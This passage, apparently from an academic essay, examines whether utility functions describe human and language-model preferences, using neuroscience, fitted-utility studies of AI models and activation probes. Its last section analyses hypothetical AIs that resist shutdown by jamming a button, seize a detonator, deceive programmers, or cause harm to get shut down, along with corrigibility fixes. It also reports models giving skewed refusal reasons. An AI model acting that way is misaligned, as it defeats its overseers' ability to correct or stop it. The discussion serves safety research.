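This is a good approximation to maximising *some* function, but it needn't be an expected utility function. Someone who put all their tokens in the first account every time, even when the second was cheaper, would score a perfect 1. All 25 questions were also of one kind, so the test couldn't detect the conflicts Lichtenstein and Slovic found between people's answers to two kinds of question.

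### Preferences made on the spot

A modest explanation of preference reversals is that people have a stable ranking but sometimes depart from it or report it badly. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to hold the stronger view that people construct their preferences when asked for them, without looking up a stored value. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) endorses this view. If this view is right, neither the choice nor the price is a distorted report of a preference that already existed.

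Tversky and colleagues' results don't settle whether people who choose consistently are consulting a stored ranking or constructing a new one in much the same way each time.

Experiments on *choice blindness* give more support to the stronger view. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. Some justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In a later experiment by the same group, when people who had accepted a swap saw the pair again, they tended to pick the face they had originally rejected.

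The invented reasons show that people can be wrong about why they chose something, but their first choice may still have expressed a real preference. The later change of preference is better evidence for construction, because a stored value shouldn't change when someone swaps a card. However, the faces were often similar and the choice had no consequences, so people may have had only a slight preference to begin with. Ruth would notice a larger difference, such as getting toast when she had ordered Thai food. Hayden and Niv make the related point that people choosing between an orange and a car can see at once which would meet their needs, without working out how much either is worth.

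In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), Kaj Sotala grants that an extremely complicated utility function could in principle describe anyone's preferences, but asks whether it would be the most useful description. Sotala suggests *decision field theory* instead. In this model, a person's attention moves between the possible consequences of each option, and support for the options builds up until one passes a threshold.

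One commenter replied that economists make quite good predictions with simple utility functions, such as that people will buy less of something when its price rises. Sotala agreed that such functions are sometimes useful simplifications. Another commenter wondered why nobody has got rich by money-pumping people, and suggested that most people refuse clever-looking bets.

### Looking for value in the brain

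If utility is something in the head that produces choices, as realists hold, brain recordings might reveal it. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from single neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. The monkeys were choosing between different amounts of two juices. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions*, describes the three types of cell they found:

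- "offer value" cells, whose firing followed the value of the amount of a particular juice on offer
- "chosen juice" cells, whose firing depended on which juice the monkey took
- "chosen value" cells, whose firing followed the value of what the monkey took, whichever juice it was

If a monkey is as likely to take one drop of grape juice as three drops of apple juice, a chosen-value cell should fire about equally for either, which looks like a common scale for unlike goods. The firing also didn't depend on which side each juice was on. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions the idea of a common scale, but it cites similar evidence from human brain scans, in which activity tracked the rate at which people would trade money for a look at an attractive face.

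Hayden and Niv argue that findings like these don't show that the brain stores values on a single scale. Anything that affects choice will go up and down with value, including attention, arousal and how vigorously an animal acts. The cells might also be responding to which juice is offered rather than to its value. If an experiment uses only a few juices, some cells that respond to a particular juice will happen to fire most for the monkey's favourite. Some cells in this region fire less for better options, and most show no relation to value.

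Another difficulty comes from an early study in which cells responded weakly to a middling reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. That looks like the result of a comparison, whereas a stored value should be an input to one. Petracca reports later experiments by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad in which the response to an option stayed the same when the alternatives changed. Hayden and Niv know of such results but think most of the evidence points the other way.

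They propose a stricter test. If cells measure value, two pictures that each signal 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one picture that signals 0.2 ml. When they wrote, they knew of nobody who had tried it.

Hayden and Niv also point out that an animal can learn what to do without storing the value of each option. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some learning methods strengthen an action when its result is better than expected and weaken it when the result is worse. An animal that learns this way could end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to take them. It would always take the third action, which is as good as any, but its tendencies don't record that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

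An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn to favour an option over its alternative without learning what it is worth. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to pick the one that lost them money.

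In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) replies that even this kind of learning uses a common scale, because the learner has to add up different rewards to know which actions to strengthen. Sripada also distinguishes a value scale that only *reflects* preferences, as in the representation theorem, from one that *generates* them. Inconsistent preferences rule out the first kind but not the second.

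For example, suppose an employer is equally likely to hire Anna, who has a pleasant personality, or Ben, who works hard. When a third candidate much like Anna applies, Anna's chances roughly halve and Ben's hardly change. Decision field theory can explain this. Ben gains support when the employer focuses on hard work. When the employer focuses on personality, Anna and the new candidate both gain support, so they split the chances Anna had before.

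Sripada is right that a brain could use a value scale and still choose inconsistently, but this gives the identification claim little support. If the employer works out the candidates' values afresh each time, and the result depends on who else has applied and where the employer's attention falls, no single function represents how much the employer cares about each candidate.

The newest experiments are also mixed. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that electrically stimulating the region disrupted monkeys' comparisons, which is evidence that its cells help cause choices. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, used nearly the same method that gave Ruth's pizza its utility of 0.7. For each of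 two monkeys, they found the mixture of a good and a bad gamble that the monkey treated as equal to a middling one. Neurons in the amygdala, another part of the brain, responded about equally to that mixture and the middling gamble.

On the other side, in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) showed monkeys each feature of an option as a separate picture and tracked their eyes. Orbitofrontal neurons responded to the value of the feature the monkey was looking at, regardless of the option's other features. This fits better with the brain comparing options one feature at a time than with it first giving each option a total value.

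### What a value signal would show about caring

If someone ran Hayden and Niv's test and the responses added up as they should, that would be good evidence for realism, because it would show that the brain has a quantity that behaves like value, not just a record of which option won. The test might also distinguish between Buchak's Alice and Bob, who both prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100. If Bob's response to $100 were twice his response to $50 and Alice's were not, we could attribute his caution to his attitude to risk. But this inference holds only if the response rises in proportion to value, which nobody has established.

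Calling the signal the *true* measure of value would still be a problem. Researchers identify value cells by matching their firing to choices. Hayden and Niv ask which of the two would show what the animal values if they later stopped matching. They call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem", because there is no independent standard to check either against. According to Petracca, the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli has a related objection. Researchers already had two notions of utility, one based on decisions and one on how outcomes feel, and Fumagalli thinks adding a neural one has made the subject less definite.

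A signal that drives choice may also leave out much of what a person cares about. It would measure wanting rather than liking, as Hayden and Niv acknowledge, so it might be very strong in Frankfurt's addict, who hates the craving. Petracca notes that choices based on moral values don't seem to depend on the orbitofrontal cortex. If so, a recording from that region could show how much Ruth wants her Thai dinner but miss the commitment that keeps her at home with her sister.

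### Telling goals from mistakes

Every Friday at eight, Ruth goes to the Thai restaurant, finds it full, and goes home to eat toast. Her behaviour fits several descriptions, including the one a friend would give, that she wants Thai food and underestimates the crowd.

| Reading | What Ruth wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Thai food | Plans reasonably, but underestimates the crowd |
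| Rational | To set out at eight and end up with toast | Does what she most wants |
| Anti-rational | To do anything else | Does what she least wants |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows the rule "set out at eight on Fridays" |

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call what an agent wants its *reward function* and the way it chooses its *planner*. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. In the rational reading of Ruth's behaviour, the reward function R is Shah's trivial utility function, which gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. In the anti-rational reading, the reward function is −R and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. In the indifferent reading, every reward is 0 and the planner produces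 her behaviour regardless of reward.

Watching Ruth for longer won't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her won't help either, because saying "I love Thai food" is also behavior, and the anti-rational Ruth would say it too.

A wrong guess about what Ruth wants could lead to a bad result for her. Suppose someone wants to help her get what she wants but knows only how she behaves. Whatever they do, at least one goal that fits her behaviour would make the result fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

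The natural response is to prefer the simplest reading. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Start with the sensible reading. Its planner and reward function together produce everything Ruth does, so we can turn them into the indifferent reading by adding a few lines that say "work out this behaviour, follow it as a rule, and want nothing". Therefore

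K(indifferent reading) ≤ K(sensible reading) + c,

where c is the length of the added lines. The same is true for the rational and anti-rational readings. It doesn't matter if "wants Thai food" is a very short way to predict Ruth's Fridays, because the program for the rule can use that shortcut as well.

We can also reverse the sensible reading by putting a minus sign in front of Ruth's wants and another in the planner to cancel it. Ruth now hates Thai food, but she plans as someone who loved it would and makes the same mistake about the crowd. This reading is about as simple as the original.

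These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible reading takes only one character to write. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such languages by requiring that the added lines be short. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible reading is *more* complex than the others. A full account of a person's errors would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument doesn't need this conjecture, because if we can't use simplicity to determine whether Ruth loves or hates Thai food, we can't use it to determine what she cares about.

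People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that we share assumptions about which goals and mistakes are reasonable, and that we don't get these assumptions from observation alone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests one such assumption, *resource rationality*, which holds that people make good use of limited time and attention. Someone who rarely thinks about restaurant crowds may well underestimate them, but it would be a strange use of effort to plan carefully for something one hates. This assumption is sensible and excludes the perverse readings, but it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it is still an assumption.

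### Removing the mistakes

Many economists who accept that people choose inconsistently still want to know what would be best for those people by their own standards. A common approach is to work out what people would choose with full information, full attention and complete self-control, and to treat those choices as their true preferences. Critics call this *preference purification*.

Correcting for mistakes seems reasonable for the two bets. If someone asks too much for the $-bet because the size of the prize distracted her, we can ignore her price and go by her choice between the bets. Some economists, including Abdellaoui and colleagues, also correct for probability weighting, but Buchak wouldn't always count that weighting as a mistake.

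In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that purification assumes there is a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that a faulty psychology keeps the person from acting on. They discuss Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is displayed first and fruit when the fruit is. He isn't misinformed about either. Someone with all of Joe's tastes but perfect reasoning, attention and self-control might still find cake more appealing when it is at the front. Reasoning well doesn't require desires to stay the same when the display changes, so removing Joe's mistakes may not produce a single ranking of cake and fruit.

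A defender could stop requiring a complete ranking. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Cake and fruit are then unranked for Joe, but both can still rank above going hungry. This approach doesn't need an inner rational agent, but it gives Joe a partial ranking instead of a utility function. Economists who use it still have to decide which of his choices to discard as mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that they can't work this out from his behaviour alone.

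### What preferences leave out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also connect preferences with what people would do if they were more thoughtful and better informed, but they don't expect the result to be a utility function. Their main complaint is that preferences are too thin to capture what people value, because they rank options without including the reasons for the ranking. People think in richer terms, such as honesty, beauty or helpfulness, and use these to form their preferences.

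Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person first *evaluates* the options separately by each value that matters, then *commensurates* these evaluations by working out how to trade them off in the situation, and finally *decides*. The second stage may fail. One of their examples is someone who must either stay in a democracy at serious risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may be clear about how much freedom and security each country offers and still have no overall preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people don't go through all three stages every time, since habit can take over.

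A utility function could score freedom and security separately and add the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this assumes people can always trade one against the other, and that the total doesn't record what justified the trade-off. They also doubt that values are simple features an observer can see in an option. For instance, to judge whether an action helps someone, an observer has to work out what that person was trying to do.

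People's reasons for their preferences matter most when circumstances change. Suppose two people both give a meal at the Thai restaurant a utility of 1, one because of the cooking and the other because a friend owns it. They make the same choices until the friend sells the restaurant and the cook stays on. We could have predicted the difference by listing "Thai food at a friend's restaurant" as a separate outcome, but only if we already knew that the friendship was one of the reasons.

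## What the fitted utilities of language models show

Armstrong and Mindermann imagined an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation. Nobody can observe a person that closely, but researchers can get much nearer with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can ask it the same question thousands of times without it remembering earlier answers, and they can record and alter its internal computations. Since 2025, several groups have estimated utility functions from models' choices and tested what these *fitted utilities* can predict.

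### From forced choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and counted how often the model picked each outcome.

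The answers vary, so no ordinary utility function reproduces them all. The researchers instead used a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which an outcome's utility changes from one occasion to the next. The utility of an outcome x follows a bell curve with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. The chance of choosing x over y is then

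P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z.

Suppose every variance is ½, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. If a language model chooses x over y 84 per cent of the time, x's average must be about 1 higher than y's, because Φ(1) is about 0.84. If it also chooses y over z 84 per cent of the time, x's average is about 2 higher than z's, and it should choose x over z about 98 per cent of the time. The researchers find the averages and variances that best fit the answers together, then check the predictions against answers they left out.

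Ruth's utilities came from gambles, but the gaps between a language model's fitted utilities come from how reliably it picks one outcome over another, which may not be the same as how much it cares. Someone who always takes $101 over $100 would get a large gap between the two, though the extra dollar hardly matters to them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added lotteries to the list of outcomes, fitted a utility to each lottery in the same way, and compared it with the lottery's expected utility. The two values were closer in more capable models, which suggests that the gaps in those models also reflect how much the model cares.

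Larger models were more coherent in other ways too. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. A utility function also predicted the larger models' choices better. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

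They treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that may answer only "A" or "B" has to pick one, even between options it doesn't rank, like the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

The best-known finding was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such figures come from fitting a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. Suppose two countries have the same a, but b is 0.5 higher for the second. One life in the second country is then worth e^(0.5/a) lives in the first, which is 1.65 if a is 1 but about 12 if a is 0.2. So if the number of lives has little effect on a model's choices, a slight preference about nationality can produce an extreme exchange rate. GPT-4o's ratio may have a different cause, but the ratio alone doesn't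 show a strong preference about nationality.

### Whether the function extends to new cases

If Ruth prefers the Thai restaurant to pizza, she should still prefer it after its cooking improves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models' preferences meet this condition. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, by weakening or strengthening one feature. For example, a series might run from a country that jails critics of its government to one that protects them by law. After discarding series with a doubtful order, they had 100 left.

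Each model then chose between each version and each of the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose an outcome over one of these 30 as the outcome improved. A curve kept the right order if it never fell. The table gives the share of curves that kept the right order, with and without *reasoning*, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers.

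| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest of three) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest of three) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Across all 16 set-ups, the average was 59.5 per cent. Reasoning usually helped, and it helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model most. Size didn't consistently help, since the middle GPT-5.4 model beat the largest both times. But the smaller models may have learned from the larger ones, so this isn't a clean test of size.

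When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to choose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. So a model may prefer outcome A to outcome B, and an improved version of A to A itself, yet choose B over the improved A. No utility function can represent all three preferences.

A curve fails the test if one version loses just one more trial out of 20 than the version below it, even though a fall from 90 to 80 per cent doesn't reverse any preference. But a flat curve passes, so a model can score well when its choices don't respond to the improvements. Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, yet its curves were notably flat, and only about 60 per cent of them showed a statistically significant trend, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which has the lowest score. These results are good evidence that fitted utilities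 extend imperfectly to new cases, but weaker evidence about which models are most coherent.

The results also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models kept the order in 68 per cent of curves about life and species but only 38 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text.

A function can also fail when only the kind of question changes and the outcomes stay the same. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a description of what someone wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, and asked them to make judgements in dollars on that person's behalf. Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another. If the flights cost $350 and $280, the first leaves the traveller $50 better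 off and the second $20. When the researchers ask how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally good, the model should answer that it must fall by $30.

Depending on the model, 42 to 88 per cent of such pairs of answers disagreed by more than chance would explain, and in 2 to 13 per cent the two methods clearly favoured different offers. Even when Ford and colleagues gave every item the dollar value that best fitted a model's answers, the typical error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. This calculation assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the traveller, but makes no assumption about which features of a flight matter.

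The answers show that models will readily give numbers that no single set of values could have produced. These conflicts resemble the ones Lichtenstein and Slovic found when people chose one bet but priced the other higher. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models were less consistent than people. We also can't infer a model's own preferences from its answers, because it was estimating someone else's.

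*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap. The preferences it estimated from models' answers to one-off questions gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than the preferences it inferred from their moves in strategic games. A constructivist can accept this, but the pattern in a model's answers may then be a poor guide to its moves.

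### How averaging can create a ranking

A model's answers often depend on which option comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders. If a model always answers "A", each outcome wins half the time, and the model appears indifferent. Averaging is reasonable if order only adds a constant bias, but less so if changing the order changes which outcomes the model ranks higher.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. The wrongs were of seven kinds, such as disloyalty and causing emotional harm. The researchers used six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, which made 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. In 36 of the 60, a single ranking of the seven kinds matched the model's more frequent answer to every question. The model followed a ranking at least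 90 per cent of the time in only 8 sets.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, it almost completely reversed Grok's ranking. But averaging each model's answers over all 12 sets gave four of the five models a coherent ranking, and those four rankings were nearly the same. These averaged rankings matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

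A made-up example shows how this can happen. The table gives the chance that a model judges the first of two wrongs to be worse.

| Comparison | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B against C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| A against C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first set, A is worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. The second set has a cycle in the opposite direction. The averages rank A worst, then B, then C, although the model never showed that ranking.

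This conflicts less than it seems to with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that fewer than 1 per cent of triples form cycles. Seven kinds of wrong make 35 triples. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of forming a cycle, about 30 per cent of sets of seven would still contain at least one. Wasson and colleagues also used wrongs of similar severity, which are harder to rank than a mixed list of outcomes, and didn't let the models reason first. It may even be right for a ranking to change between mild and severe wrongs. But no ranking of values can explain a change that depends only on which wrong comes first.

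Choices about money are more orderly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated returns and risks. All twelve reliably preferred an investment with a higher return and less risk, and their choices were almost always transitive. But when the two investments were identical, most of the models strongly favoured one label over the other. Adding a third option that was plainly worse could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other.

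The Thurstonian method infers the gaps between fitted utilities from choice probabilities. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity isn't. If they're right, we can trust a fitted function's ranking of two investments more than its estimate of how far apart they are.

### Whether preferred outcomes motivate models

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for something they want, as people usually do. They fitted utilities for seven models over policies and over lives saved across different countries, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

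The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The instructions described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome was tied to each.

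| What the instructions changed | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal for effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance for every model on every task. The other rows rule out some easy explanations. The models could do better work, and the judges could recognise it. The models also weren't ignoring the sponsor, since their work for a harmful cause got worse.

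Appeals for effort improved the models' work, so the models hadn't been doing their best. An agent that cared about saving these lives and could do better work would have done it. A defender of fitted utilities therefore can't explain the equal quality by saying that the models wanted both outcomes and, since effort has no downside for them, did their best for either.

This is a serious problem for realists who want to read fitted utilities as strengths of desire, because desires normally affect what we do as well as how we answer questions about them. Constructivists have to limit their claim to how a model chooses between "A" and "B", because a function that described its behaviour more generally would also have to cover how well it writes.

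Preferences do affect some behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how five models ranked 72 entities that people might donate to (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026). In separate conversations, they then asked the models to advise a user on where to give money. The advice followed the rankings closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low.

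Their reasons for refusing also changed. When three of the models refused to advise on a favourite, they nearly always said that giving was a personal decision. For the entities they liked least, they gave this reason only a little over half the time and often cited neutrality instead. A user who saw one refusal could not tell that the model's ranking had influenced it.

The results for performance were mixed. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they ranked higher, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The gap was under one percentage point in the only model for which they give figures. They found no effect on harder tasks that required several steps and software tools, though their sample was too small to detect a slight one.

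Advising someone where to donate is nearly the same task as ranking the recipients, so the strong results are for the behavior most similar to the ranking itself. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their other preferences when they are doing a job for a user. Another possibility is that the rankings reflect associations from the training text rather than goals. Not all the evidence on effort is negative, however. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist at a task leading to a donation depends on who will receive it. A preference might affect persistence without affecting quality, or the reverse.

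### A direction for preference

As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers, whose weights researchers choose so that the sum predicts something. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict fitted utilities, and for larger models these worked nearly as well as the utilities themselves. But activations also carry information about an outcome's topic. A probe could use the topic alone to predict that a model likes mathematics and dislikes violence, without finding anything that represents liking.

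In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the two. They had two models choose which of two tasks to carry out, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a probe to predict those utilities from the models' activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. The predictions remained accurate on topics the researchers had left out of the training. A similar probe that used another system's representation of the tasks' content did worse.

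The researchers then altered the activations while Gemma read a pair of tasks, adding the direction to those for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. By varying the strength and sign of this change, they could move the chance that Gemma chose a given task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The change also affected behaviour outside these paired choices, including whether Gemma refused harmful requests.

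This is the best evidence here for realism about utility in language models. Something inside Gemma tracks its ranking of tasks, and manipulating it can change Gemma's choices, much as stimulating a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex disrupts its comparison of juices. This result doesn't contradict Zhou and Ackerman, who tested how well models work for an outcome, not which task they pick. But the same method failed to control Qwen's choices. Several unrelated directions also predicted preferences, so the probe hadn't found a unique representation of Gemma's utilities.

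In *The Value Axis* (2026), Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey describe a second direction with a similar name but a different meaning. They use "value" as reinforcement learning researchers do, for how likely the current course of action is to succeed. They prepared conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and found the direction in which Qwen3-8B's activations move once it has satisfied the rule. The activations also lie further in this direction when the model is confident about a mathematical answer or when code is correct. Pushing them further in this direction makes the model less likely to stop and correct itself.

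After training, this direction is only weakly linked to preference. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from lists. The preferred word scored highest on this direction in 21 per cent of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36 per cent afterwards. But raising an option's score while the model read the list didn't make the model choose that option more often. The direction seems to measure the model's assessment of whether it is doing well, rather than the strength of its preference for an option.

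Both studies give a realist more to work from than choices, which are usually the only evidence available. Researchers can also collect independent evidence about beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then work out which utilities would make that decision the best one. If the model's stated probabilities accurately report its beliefs, this method can separate its beliefs from its desires, which Ruth's choices alone couldn't do.

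### Whose preferences they are

A chatbot normally plays a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make the same model play a different character, or *persona*. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play an evil character. On the probe, harmless tasks scored an average of 4.5 points higher than harmful ones when Gemma played the assistant, but 1.2 points lower when it played the evil character. The probe that used only the content of the conversation didn't show this reversal, so the wording of the prompt doesn't easily explain it.

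The researchers trained their probe only on the assistant's choices, but its predictions also had a weak positive correlation (0.24) with the evil persona's utilities. Those utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, which suggests that the probe had not simply learned what the assistant likes. Altering activations along the assistant's direction also shifted the choices of all six characters the researchers tested, from about 5 to about 95 per cent on average.

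So at least in Gemma, different characters seem to share some of the mechanism for marking a task as good, but disagree about which tasks are good. This sharing may depend on how the character is created. When Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, instead of just prompting it, a probe fitted to the ordinary assistant predicted almost nothing about the sadist's preferences.

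If this is right, the fitted utilities most naturally belong to the persona. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that stayed the same across a model's characters and found no clear sign of any. Such preferences would have supported the view, held by some people, that a single agent plays all the characters. The researchers add that something seems to need broadly consistent preferences to fare well or badly, which would make a persona a likelier candidate than the model that produces it, though they don't claim that either has feelings.

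*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that personas fully explain models' preferences. It finds that models have strong and stable preferences about how to spend their time, including a dislike of tedious work that isn't just a dislike of long tasks. A helpful and honest assistant shouldn't mind tedium, and the paper suggests that models have private preferences roughly as individual people do. But an assistant that learned to talk from human writing might well pick up the common human dislike of dull work. To show that the dislike belongs to the model rather than the assistant persona, we would need to find it when the model plays characters who have no reason to share it.

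For constructivists, the question of ownership is about which choices to group together. The assistant's choices fit one function fairly well, and the evil character's fit another. We could give the model a single function by including the prompt in every outcome, so that harmful tasks are good when it is playing a villain and bad when it isn't. But like Shah's trivial utility function, that function wouldn't help us predict the model's choices in a role we hadn't seen.

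Realists can also point to the shared direction and the effect of altering it. But that direction doesn't contain a fixed set of values. What Gemma will treat as good also depends on which character it is playing, and a utility function fitted to the assistant's choices leaves that out.

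## Changing the utility function to make an AI safe

While some researchers fit utilities to the choices of Gemma, an existing model, others have asked what utility function to give an AI that nobody has built yet. They usually imagine an agent that maximises expected utility and a designer who can give it any utility function. If the function might lead to something terrible, the designer changes it, perhaps by adding a penalty for damage or extra utility for accepting shutdown.

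Critics object that this treats the utility function as separate from the agent's goals. An expected utility maximiser has no goals apart from its utility function, so whatever the designer adds becomes one more thing it pursues. Suppose an AI could get more of what it wants by deceiving its programmers, and they subtract a penalty for deception from its utility function. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that the AI would then have a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. They would rather build an AI that has no motive to deceive.

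Whether the complaint is fair depends on the edit.

### Paying an AI to accept shutdown

Suppose an AI manages a building site. Finishing the building has a utility of 10 and early shutdown has a utility of 0. If the AI leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press it, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Jamming the button would delay the work and lower the utility of finishing to 9, but the AI would then be certain to finish, so it jams the button. It would do this even without any fear of death, because being shut down would prevent it from finishing the building.

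The designer could give shutdown a utility of 10 as well. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 and jamming it is worth 9, so the AI leaves it alone. The less utility the AI loses by tampering, the more exact the utility of shutdown has to be. If shutdown were worth 20, the AI would want someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues warn that an AI that couldn't reach the button itself might deliberately do harm to get people to press it.

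Adding 10 to the utility of only the outcomes with a shutdown changes what the agent prefers, whereas adding 10 to every outcome would not. Soares and colleagues make this point, so they can't be mistaking the added utility for something outside the agent's preferences.

A fixed payment also stops working when the AI's prospects change. If a windfall raises the value of the building to 15, the AI will resist shutdown again, and if a strike lowers it to 5, the AI will seek shutdown. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposes a payment that adjusts itself. In its example, a guard is ready to detonate explosives if an AI turns against people, but a clever AI would seize the detonator first. To prevent this, the designer picks a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, and corrects the AI's utilities so that it expects to do equally well whatever the result. If one result almost always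 sets off the explosives, the AI then has no reason to seize the detonator. The designer doesn't need to understand the rest of the AI's utility function to do this.

Soares and colleagues study a version with three steps. The AI takes an action a₁, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. Let U_N be the utility function for its normal work and U_S a function that rewards shutting down properly. The combined function is

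U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does,

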